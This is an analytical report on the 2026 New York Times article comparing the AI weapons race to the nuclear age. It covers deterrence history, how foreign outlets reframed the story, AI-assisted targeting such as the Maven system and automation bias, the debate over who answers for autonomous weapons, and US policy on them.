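# "Mutually automated destruction": the nuclear comparison for the race in AI weapons

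## What the article said and the nuclear terms it used

The New York Times published "Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race," by Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano, on 12 April 2026. The article covers the competition among states to build weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), especially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The reporters drew on Emelia Probasco, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's notice of the article, *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026).

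The three reporters compared the current buildup of AI weapons to the start of the nuclear age in the 1940s. People who accept that comparison tend to accept its lessons too, for instance that rivals who can destroy each other will hold back, or that treaties can limit arsenals. How far those lessons apply to AI weapons depends on how well the comparison fits.

### The reporters' claims

The article opens with a military parade that China held in Beijing in September 2025, according to a summary on Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026), a course site at Eastern Michigan University. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, lists what was on display: uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and "collaborative combat aircraft", which are jets that fly themselves alongside piloted planes. The Turkish news site Harici gives the fullest retelling of the article in *Pentagon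 warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*. Harici reports that the Times cited three defense and intelligence sources, and that Pentagon officials studied the parade, concluded that the United States had fallen behind, and called on American companies to speed up production.

Another account, written by the Russian state outlet RT and republished by Torre News as *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* (2026), quotes the Times more directly. Officials believed that "America's program for unmanned combat drones was lagging China's", and they thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. The evidence for these two kinds of lead differs. A parade shows that a country has built an airframe, or a model of one, but very little about whether the software inside can find a target. The claim about factories is easier to believe, and the Times apparently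 relied on it, since in the RT account China's strength is making autonomous weapons "at a scale the Pentagon cannot match". The example is the Jiutian, a large jet-powered drone that is supposed to carry up to 100 smaller attack drones.

The reporters' example of the American response was Anduril, a private weapons company. According to Harici, Anduril started producing AI-supported drones in February 2026, three months early, in direct response to the aircraft shown in Beijing. The month looks wrong, because Anduril said on 23 March that it had begun building its Fury, a collaborative combat aircraft, in Ohio, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* also gives March, and says the original target was July.

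The parade may have hurried the schedule, but it cannot be the reason the factory exists, because Anduril announced the project nearly eight months before the parade. Plant Services counts 557 days from the announcement to the first Ohio-built Fury, which left the line on 27 July 2026, so the announcement came in January 2025. The factory also did not at first look much like the mass production that "arms race" suggests. Reporters from Air & Space Forces Magazine who toured it found around 30 workers, some 22 workstations and no robots, and the company was aiming for about 50 aircraft a year to begin with. The Air Force chose the Fury for production only in June.

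The article's budget figure was soon out of date. Harici reports it as more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, which matches the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon had sought for fiscal 2026. Nine days after the article appeared, defense officials briefed the press on the next year's request. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives the new numbers: $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack), and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft. The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. The $53.6 billion is four times the earlier figure but covers more kinds of spending, so the two are not exactly comparable.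 Both are requests, which Congress may refuse, but the reporters if anything understated how fast the money was growing.

The reporters described a race among many countries, not just two or three. In Harici's summary, Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran are investing heavily in military AI alongside Russia, the United States and China, while France, Germany and Poland are adding to their arsenals. All are preparing for battles of "drone versus drone" and "algorithm versus algorithm". The reporters also found it hard to identify a leader, which seems inconsistent with the officials' alarm.

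The article raised three concerns about the race in AI weapons: machines might come to decide for themselves when to use lethal force, systems that never tire could make combat less predictable, and the fighting could become too fast for humans to control. It also qualified its nuclear comparison, saying that people knew what the atomic bomb did, whereas the world is only beginning to find out what AI can do in war.

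### Who decides to fire

Much military AI does not fire weapons. The subtitle of Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*, lists automated targeting and autonomous weapons separately. The distinction is useful because the worry about machines deciding to kill applies very differently to each.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to a person. For example, a program might go through a day of drone footage, mark a dozen vehicles that look like rocket launchers, and list them by confidence score. An officer then reads the list and decides to strike two of them, though the software may have heavily influenced that decision.

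An autonomous weapon selects its own target. For example, someone might launch a drone over a stretch of the front that compares what its camera sees with stored images of tanks and dives on the first match. The person who launches it chooses the area and the type of target, but the drone selects the particular tank and the moment to strike, when a school bus might be parked beside it.

Two further phrases describe how much control a person keeps over attacks. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. A drone might find a tank, for example, then circle until its operator presses a button. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can start attacks by itself, while a person watches and can stop them. A typical example is a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to switch it off. If the person does nothing, the drone does not attack,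 but the gun fires. The gun is therefore an autonomous weapon with a stop switch, which is useful only if the sailor has time to press it.

Press accounts often call all of these things "autonomous". A Fury flies without a pilot, but a person may still choose its targets. The article also mentioned the Lancet, a Russian drone that loiters over an area and then crashes into its target, and which according to Torre News now has autonomous targeting features. The Lancet meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if its software chooses the target, but not if the software only keeps the drone pointed at a tank its operator has already chosen. The budget figures have the same weakness, since the $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" will buy many drones that people steer by hand.

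### Assured destruction

The title is a pun on "mutually assured destruction". Whoever wrote it changed one word and kept the initials, MAD.

The phrase belongs to the theory of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. Suppose a government believes that an attack would bring it a gain *G*, that the victim could do damage *C* in return, and that the chance of the victim really doing so is *p*. The government then has reason to hold back if

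*p* × *C* > *G*.

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, thought deterrence required both terms on the left. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), he argued that a country that wants to deter needs an ability to retaliate that is "actual" and also "credible". The actual ability is *C*. Credibility is *p*, and it depends only on what the would-be attacker believes. The attacker has to believe both that the weapons work and that the other side would use them.

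An attacker can try to change this sum by striking first. If a surprise attack destroys the victim's weapons on the ground, *C* falls toward zero and deterrence weakens, however fierce the victim's threats were. The remedy is a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and still retaliate. In 1967, according to McNamara, the United States had 1,000 missile launchers underground, 656 more on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers, about 40 percent of them on high alert. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet first strike could have destroyed four-fifths of the alert force and still left enough weapons to do that much damage.

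Mutually assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither side then gains anything by striking first, so each has a reason not to attack.

Mutually assured destruction deters an attacker because destruction is assured. The headline replaces "assured" with "automated", which describes how destruction would happen but not whether it would happen or how bad it would be. The headline therefore keeps the dread of the original phrase but drops the part that was meant to prevent war. AI weapons might deter too, as Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey maintains, but that claim needs an argument, which the headline's pun doesn't provide.

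### From monopoly to stalemate

No such condition existed in the 1940s. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and was the only country that had any for the next four years. A PBS timeline of the period lists an American war plan from March 1949 to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs, when the Soviet Union had none to use in return.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced the test on 23 September in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), calmly presenting it as something his government had always expected. According to *President Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009), most American officials had expected the test to come years later, and the news caused a panic among them.

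Having the bomb did not by itself enable two countries to destroy each other, because they also needed a way to deliver it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* (1963) recounts that the Soviet Union had bombers that could strike the heart of North America only by 1955. Even then, American planners thought the United States would come out ahead in a nuclear war. A secret body called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated each year for the president how such a war would go, and National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) traces how its conclusions changed. In the subcommittee's 1958 scenario, a Soviet attack with 553 weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans. The American reply killed 71 million people in the Soviet bloc and China at once and 196 million within a month.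 The subcommittee nonetheless judged that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". In 1962 it still expected American forces to remain superior. In 1963 it found for the first time that neither country could get through a full exchange without very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States fired first. President Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

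McNamara told the National Security Council much the same late that year. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he estimated 50 to 100 million deaths on each side. He said that "there would be no winner", although the United States would have the stronger forces left at the end, so the stalemate did not require equal arsenals.

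It did require that Soviet weapons survive an American first strike, and that took longer. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal 1968 budget, McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had between 310 and 364 intercontinental missiles in 1966, against 934 American ones. Well over a third of the Soviet launchers were unprotected. He expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred more by 1971, most of them in hardened silos. If the United States struck first that year, the Soviet reply would still kill 28 percent of Americans. By 1967 the Harvard scientist Paul Doty was writing of a "condition of mutual deterrence", which he thought was an unpleasant code to live by but one that had worked (National Security Archive, 2021).

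The headline and the comparison therefore refer to different situations, nearly twenty years apart. In the 1940s one country, and then two, had a new weapon, and no stable standoff restrained them. MAD is the standoff that followed once both had built forces able to survive a first strike. The same AI weapons cannot be in both situations at once. Someone who believes they are where nuclear weapons were in the 1940s should expect a dangerous period with no settled rules, while someone who believes they have already produced a kind of MAD should expect fear to make rivals cautious.

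The reporters' caveat about not knowing what AI will do to war is, if anything, one of the better reasons for comparing the present with the 1940s. After August 1945 everyone knew what one bomb did to one city, but nobody knew what a war between two nuclear powers would look like. According to the National Security Archive, the American studies of the Truman years did not even estimate the effect of a Soviet attack on the United States.

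## How outlets in other countries retold the article

Outlets in several other countries retold the Times article within two days, and most treated it mainly as news about who is ahead. Some kept the comparison with the 1940s, but more repeated the claim that the United States had fallen behind, and editors often made that claim stronger than the American officials had.

On 13 April 2026, the Arabic-language site Noon Post published a full translation titled *التدمير الآلي المتبادل* (roughly, "mutual automated destruction"). It names Sheera Frenkel as the author and credits Noon Post with "translation and editing". The title keeps part of the pun, since readers who know the standard Arabic phrase for mutually assured destruction will notice the changed word, but it loses the initials MAD.

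The Japanese site Gigazine kept the nuclear comparison, the point that machines can fight around the clock, and Palmer Luckey's argument that AI weapons could deter an attack. Techloy, a technology site, stressed an American scramble to catch up with China. A few searches each in Chinese, Ukrainian, Russian, Spanish and German found no retelling, but they could easily have missed one.

### Three short versions

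The table compares three retellings in English, published on the Turkish site Harici, on Torre News and on the Indian news app Inshorts. The Inshorts item, *US falls behind Russia and China in AI drone race* (Gupta, 2026), is 59 words long.

| Outlet | Country | Headline | Nuclear comparison | Deterrence argument | Escalation warning | Material of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harici | Turkey | "Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development" | Yes, with the caveat that AI's effects are less well known | No | No | Putin's order for a national AI plan; Russia's drone troops and drone numbers |
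| Torre News, apparently from RT | Russia | "US losing AI drone race to Russia and China - NYT" | No | No | No | A CNN report from September 2025 |
| Gupta, for Inshorts | India | "US falls behind Russia and China in AI drone race: Report" | No | No | No | None |

The evidence that RT wrote the text on Torre News is indirect but strong. Gupta opens with the same claim in almost the same words, repeats two of the same quotations and refers readers to RT for more, so RT evidently ran the story. The Torre News page also has a "read more" link to a video of Russia testing a robot that fires mortars, as one would expect on a Russian outlet's own page.

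If that is right, Gupta shortened RT's summary, so the Russian and Indian versions are not independent readings of the Times. Inshorts readers got the American article third-hand, after a Russian editor had decided what mattered in it.

### From a lagging program to a lost race

As Torre News quotes them, the officials claimed only that one American program, for combat drones, lagged China's. Their claim about Russia was limited to its factories.

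RT combines the two claims in its first sentence, reporting that the United States "has fallen behind Russia and China on the development of AI-powered drones". This wording broadens combat drones to AI-powered drones in general and changes Russia's lead in factories to a lead in developing the drones themselves. The sentence still attributes the claim to unnamed officials, but the headline leaves them out, credits the Times, and replaces "fallen behind" with "losing".

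The last change matters because "losing" suggests a contest with a defined end, and nobody has said what would end this one. A program can lag one year and lead a few years later, and a government that hears it is behind may spend more.

RT's one addition makes the American lag look even broader. According to Torre News, CNN had "similarly reported" in September 2025 that Washington was trying to catch up on military drones, citing Major General Curt Taylor, who commands the US Army's 1st Armored Division. But the CNN report was about small, inexpensive drones, which American contractors had been unable to make because they had spent years on jets and tanks. The drones in Beijing that alarmed the Pentagon were aircraft meant to fly beside piloted fighters. A country could easily be good at making one kind and bad at making the other, so the CNN report doesn't confirm what the officials told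 the Times.

The RT text also presents autonomy as an achievement rather than a danger. The Times reporters worried that machines might come to decide for themselves when to kill. In its subheading, RT describes Moscow and Beijing as "rapidly developing" aircraft that find and strike targets without human command, and it uses this as part of the evidence that they are winning. Someone who read only this version would conclude that Russia and China have mastered a technology that America's slow procurement system cannot deliver, and would have little reason to think it might endanger its owners.

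Harici strengthened the claim in another way, by attributing it to the US Department of War instead of the Times's three sources. Harici wrote in its first sentence that the department "has determined" that Russian and Chinese work has surpassed American efforts, and used "Pentagon warns" in the headline. This makes what a few officials told reporters sound like a formal finding. The headline also covers all autonomous weapons, a much larger category than combat drones.

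Harici goes further in its one-line description for search engines, saying the lag prompted "a $13 billion funding bid". This reverses the order of events if the money is the fiscal 2026 request, which the Pentagon published in June 2025, more than two months before the parade.

Harici's article is more careful than its headline. It reports that the Times found it difficult to say which country leads overall, and it lists the other countries in the race, from India to Poland. The many people who read only headlines would not learn that the ranking was uncertain. The RT text and Gupta's summary include neither the caveat nor the list.

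Harici also said more about Russia. On 10 April, two days before the Times article, Putin told the government and regional administrations to draw up a national plan for using AI. According to Harici, he said that AI was changing the whole Russian way of life, including defense, and that Russia needed its own AI for national security. Harici added that Russia had set up "unmanned systems troops" in autumn 2025 and that its army had acquired more than 1.5 million drones in 2024.

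None of this shows that Russia leads in AI weapons. The plan is for the whole country, and an instruction to write it is an early step. The 1.5 million drones are "of various types", so it is unclear how many use any AI, and they arrived the year before the new troops existed. Still, the additions would give a Turkish reader the impression that Russia's leaders are organizing the state for the race, a broader claim than any made by the American officials quoted in the Times.

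Ranking countries also fits poorly with the nuclear comparison, because once each superpower could destroy the other, having stronger forces no longer meant winning. Readers who first see the AI buildup described as a kind of nuclear standoff may therefore ask whether a lead would protect anybody. If it is presented as a race that America is losing, they will more likely ask how America can catch up. RT's version gives its readers no reason to ask the first question. Gigazine kept both the comparison and Luckey's argument, so its readers could at least consider it.

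### An older habit

RT has an obvious interest in American weakness, but editors outside Russia had been doing the same thing to stories about American drones. In July 2025 the Times reported on a four-day exercise in Alaska, where companies tested prototype attack drones while soldiers tried to stop them with electronic equipment. The Bulgarian site Fakti wrote in *The New York Times: The US is defenseless in drone warfare* (2025) that the exercise showed how "unprepared" the United States could be for a war with large numbers of drones. The headline changed "unprepared" to "defenseless", and a subheading added that the latest tests prove it. Bulgaria is a NATO member and relies on American protection, so its readers had more reason to be alarmed than pleased.

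In July 2026 InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site that translates the foreign press, published a translation of a Foreign Affairs essay. The browser tab shows the original title, "Losing the War of the Future", but the headline on the page is *США уже проигрывают войну будущего* (2026), or "The US is already losing the war of the future", followed by a statement that American superiority is over. The original title was also pessimistic, but InoSMI added the word "already".

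InoSMI made a larger change in August, to another Foreign Affairs essay. The page's tab title means "America's military revolution: a slipping chance", while InoSMI's headline is *Америка проигрывает гонку вооружений, но у нее еще есть шанс. Только один* (2026), "America is losing the arms race, but it still has a chance. Only one." In its summary on the same page, InoSMI warns that the United States *will* lose the technological race unless its military changes how it buys advanced equipment. The headline turns that warning about the future into a description of the present, much as RT did with the drones.

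American writers had supplied much of this language. In December 2025 the Times editorial board, which is separate from the paper's newsroom, published an opinion series called "Overmatched". According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the board warned that cheap autonomous swarms were changing war faster than the Pentagon could adapt, and that the United States was falling dangerously behind China and Russia. RT's headline, which ends with "NYT", is arguably closer to what the board wrote in December than to what the reporters found in April.

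CSET, whose analyst the reporters had interviewed, summarized the article in one sentence as an examination of an accelerating global race to develop autonomous weapons and of how countries are bringing them into modern warfare. The summary is neutral and names no country as the leader. Although its writers knew the subject well, they left out the nuclear comparison, which was the article's main idea.

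Later in the year, a different Times report, by its chief China correspondent Chris Buckley, presented China as the worried side. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan retold it on 30 November under the headline *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), which means "Beijing sounds the alarm: Washington's 'algorithms' shake nuclear deterrence". In April, RT had told its readers that America was losing to China. Both can be accurate accounts of what officials fear, since each government may worry most about whatever the other does well, but neither headline shows which country is ahead.

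## How AI enters the decision to strike a target

The decision to kill, which the Times reporters feared machines might take over, comes near the end of a longer sequence, and software already does much of the earlier work. Armies divide the sequence differently, but it usually has eight steps: collect information, detect objects in it, identify them, rank them, match a weapon to each, approve the attack, attack, and assess the damage. The officer who approves the attack may have little influence on the result if software has already settled the first five steps.

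### From sensor to strike

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video automatically. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, then Palantir, a data company, took over.

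People first fell behind in collecting intelligence. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Analysts also had to piece together data from systems that could not exchange it, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that gathering the data took 97 percent of their time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. Maven gathers the data for them. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, combined data from 179 sources on one map. People still decide where to send drones and what to look for.

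Image-recognition models scan live video and satellite pictures and draw a box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects each detection.

Identification is harder. Even if the label "truck" is correct, someone has to establish whose truck it is, what it is doing there and whether the law allows an attack on it. Maven also contains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the program said these can go through thousands of detections and find patterns over time, such as a truck that returns to the same warehouse every night. An analyst has to judge what the pattern means.

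Software has taken on the largest role in ranking targets and matching weapons to them. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to identify the top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. For each target, Maven proposes aircraft or missiles that could reach it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. In the older procedure that Defense One (2026) describes, a specialist called a weaponeer matched targets with munitions, and a lawyer advised the commander on the consequences of a strike.

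A person approves the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). The user can send the order from the same screen, and an aircrew or missile unit carries it out. Drones then film the result, and someone decides whether to strike again. Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop, by the definitions used earlier.

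The Iran war shows how many targets such a system can handle. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity, or about 320 a day since the war began.

The first-day figure is limited as evidence of Maven's speed, because intelligence staffs build databases of thousands of possible targets before a war, and many of the 1,000 had probably been on file for years. The later figures are better evidence of how fast the Americans could find and process new targets.

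None of these numbers measures accuracy. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but gives no error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed in Iran.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can classify most objects correctly even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose that sensors pick up 10,000 objects, 100 of which are missile launchers. If the detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 90 correct flags and 198 false alarms, so only about 31 percent of its flags are right.

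In general, if a share *p* of the objects are real targets, and the detector flags a share *s* of the real ones and a share *f* of the others, then

share of flags that are right = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is a property of the place, not the software. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would flag 900 of them and 180 other objects, and 83 percent of its flags would be correct. A trial on a range full of launchers is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform over a city with three launchers.

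An analyst confirms or rejects each label to remove the 198 false alarms. If analysts catch nine in ten of them and wrongly reject none of the launchers, about 20 false alarms remain alongside the 90 correctly flagged launchers. Whether analysts can be that accurate depends on how much time they have.

### Minutes per target

Suppose twenty officers work ten hours each, for a total of 12,000 minutes. If the software gives them 1,000 targets, they have 12 minutes for each one. With 5,000 targets they have 2.4 minutes, which is enough to look at a picture and read a summary, but probably not to find out when somebody last checked the file.

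Twenty is a realistic number. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. If 2,000 officers worked the same ten hours on the same 1,000 targets, they would have 20 hours of staff time for each target. If Cukor's estimate holds, only 3 percent of that time, or 36 minutes, would go to analysis, and the rest would be drudgery. Even if software did all of the gathering for the twenty, they would have only 12 minutes to analyze each target.

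A military could use the saved labor to check targets instead. But the figures people cite in Maven's favor measure speed and headcount, and a commander who can strike more targets in a day will usually want to do so.

### Trusting the machine's advice

Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes missed a problem or gave bad advice. The gauges were always correct. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time,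 compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When it gave bad advice, the students who had it followed that advice about 65 percent of the time.

These were students in a cheap simulator, and trained officers might do better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a test closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then offered many of them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew most. So training probably helps, though a short course might teach an officer just enough to trust AI too much. Neither experiment put anyone under fire or gave them hundreds of cases in a shift.

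If reviewers in the illustration above approved a third of the false alarms, 66 wrong targets would be attacked along with the 90 launchers. That means 42 percent of the attacks would hit the wrong target, even though a person had approved each one.

### Strikes that went wrong

The clearest investigated case is more than twenty years old and involved programmed rules, not AI that learns from data. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings the next year. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming radar-homing missile. The rules for that classification were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The aircraft's identification signal had also failed. A human approved the launch, but the Patriot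 crew had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

The evidence for present-day AI is more contested. For *'Lavender'* (2024), a report in the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a program that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. They told him that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, automation bias was a routine part of approving strikes.

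The most often cited case from the Iran war is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 170 people, most of them students. A preliminary American investigation found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The school had once been part of a military base, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the base, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

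Later reporting pointed to human error and poor handling of records. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody read the note and the relevant computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

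AI's part in the strike is disputed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but it turned that intelligence into an attack faster and left fewer chances to check it. This is plausible, and the calculation of minutes per target supports it. But the argument is about how such systems work in general. To confirm it for Minab, an investigator would need to know how long anyone spent on that target and what the software showed them. The same facts could also support using more software, since a system that linked the analyst's note to the target list might have saved the school.

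### Weapons that choose in flight

Some drones carry out the last steps of a strike themselves, mainly because of jamming. Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and an enemy who jams the link usually defeats the drone. In Ukraine, a strike by one small piloted drone can require a team of three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A drone that can recognize its own target needs no link for the last steps and far fewer people.

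Russia's Lancet drone shows how gradual the change is. In early versions, an operator watched the video and steered the drone into the target. Footage that Russian channels posted from late 2023 shows a frame around a vehicle and a caption indicating that the drone has locked on, which may mean only that it is following a vehicle the operator picked. The Lancet's maker, ZALA, has also advertised a later model that selects targets itself. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often Lancets do this in combat, because video of a strike looks much the same whether the operator or the drone chose the target.

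CSIS considers another Russian drone, the V2U, the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but says nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Later in the same paper, while urging the United States to hurry, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems." The earlier, more cautious statement seems safer to rely on.

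A drone that chooses its own target detects, identifies and attacks it within seconds. People set the drone up before launch, but no one approves the particular target. If jamming has cut the link, no one can call the drone back or see what it hit.

With no analyst to reject a false alarm, the drone would attack the wrong thing. In the illustration with 100 launchers, a drone that dived on its first match would do so about two times in three. It would do much better over a front line with many tanks and no civilians, so a commander can prevent many errors by choosing the area well. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, would make it even harder for anyone to review each choice.

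### Who answers for a wrong strike

Many people object to autonomous weapons however accurate they are. They argue that a machine cannot weigh the value of a life, because it compares an image with stored patterns and does not understand that killing is serious or that there might be a reason to hold back. A soldier who sees through a rifle sight that an enemy is carrying a wounded friend may decide not to fire, even though the law would allow it.

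The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) added an argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots*. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and they could not foresee every choice it would make. The commander who sent it did not control which target it picked. The weapon itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that it is wrong to wage war with a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for the people it kills.

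The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a commander cannot be held responsible for a weapon he does not fully control. An artillery officer does not control exactly where each shell lands either, but he can be held responsible for firing near a village with guns he knows are inaccurate. The Pentagon takes a similar view. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself."

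This works only if the commander knows roughly how often the weapon errs, as the artillery officer does. If nobody has measured the error rate in conditions like those where the weapon will be used, he is guessing, and blaming him for the result seems unfair. The same problem arises with decision-support systems, which Sparrow was not writing about. An officer with 2.4 minutes per target has formally approved each one, but he may have had no real chance to discover that a file was ten years old.

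Supporters usually reply that better identification can spare civilians. Frightened and exhausted people also make mistakes, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine could be more careful than a soldier because it does not need to shoot first to save itself. A drone that could reliably tell a school bus from a troop carrier, and avoided hitting the bus, would save lives whether or not it understood what a life is.

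The reply answers Sparrow only in part, because reducing wrongful deaths does not settle who should be held responsible for those that remain. The reply also depends on how many strikes the better technology leads to. Suppose that an air force hits 100 targets a day and 4 percent are mistakes, or 4 a day. Software halves the error rate to 2 percent but lets the air force hit 1,000 targets a day. The number of mistaken strikes then rises to 20 a day, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. Whether AI spares civilians therefore depends partly on how commanders use the extra speed, and no military has published the error rates needed to settle the rest of the question.

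### The American rule and its overdue revision

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon in essentially the same way as this report did earlier, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the definition is almost unchanged from 2012.

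The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban the weapons, as Lawfare explains, though many people, some of them in the Pentagon, believe it does. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before use, but the department can waive this review for urgent military need. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review.

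The directive doesn't define how much human judgment is appropriate. A commander who picks the area, the hour and the type of target and then launches a drone has exercised some. The official who told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" therefore overstated the rule. Allies use similarly vague language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement."

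Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a person chooses what to attack. CSIS argues that the definition should change to include software that can pick targets and direct weapons without an operator, even if the missiles themselves are ordinary. This seems right, since it makes little difference to the people at the target whether the program that chose them ran inside the missile or on a server.

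On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, but it did not specify whether the new version should be stricter or looser. Other parts of the memorandum could support either, since agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but must also keep their AI controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and correct it as needed. The second requirement will be hard to meet for a drone built to keep attacking after it loses its radio link.

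The memorandum also addressed a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models Maven used in Iran. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. It adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any leading AI model in one. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system they depend on. The military therefore still decides how far to trust the technology, and Nguyen and Horowitz, at the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that accountability for its use also stays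 within the chain of command.

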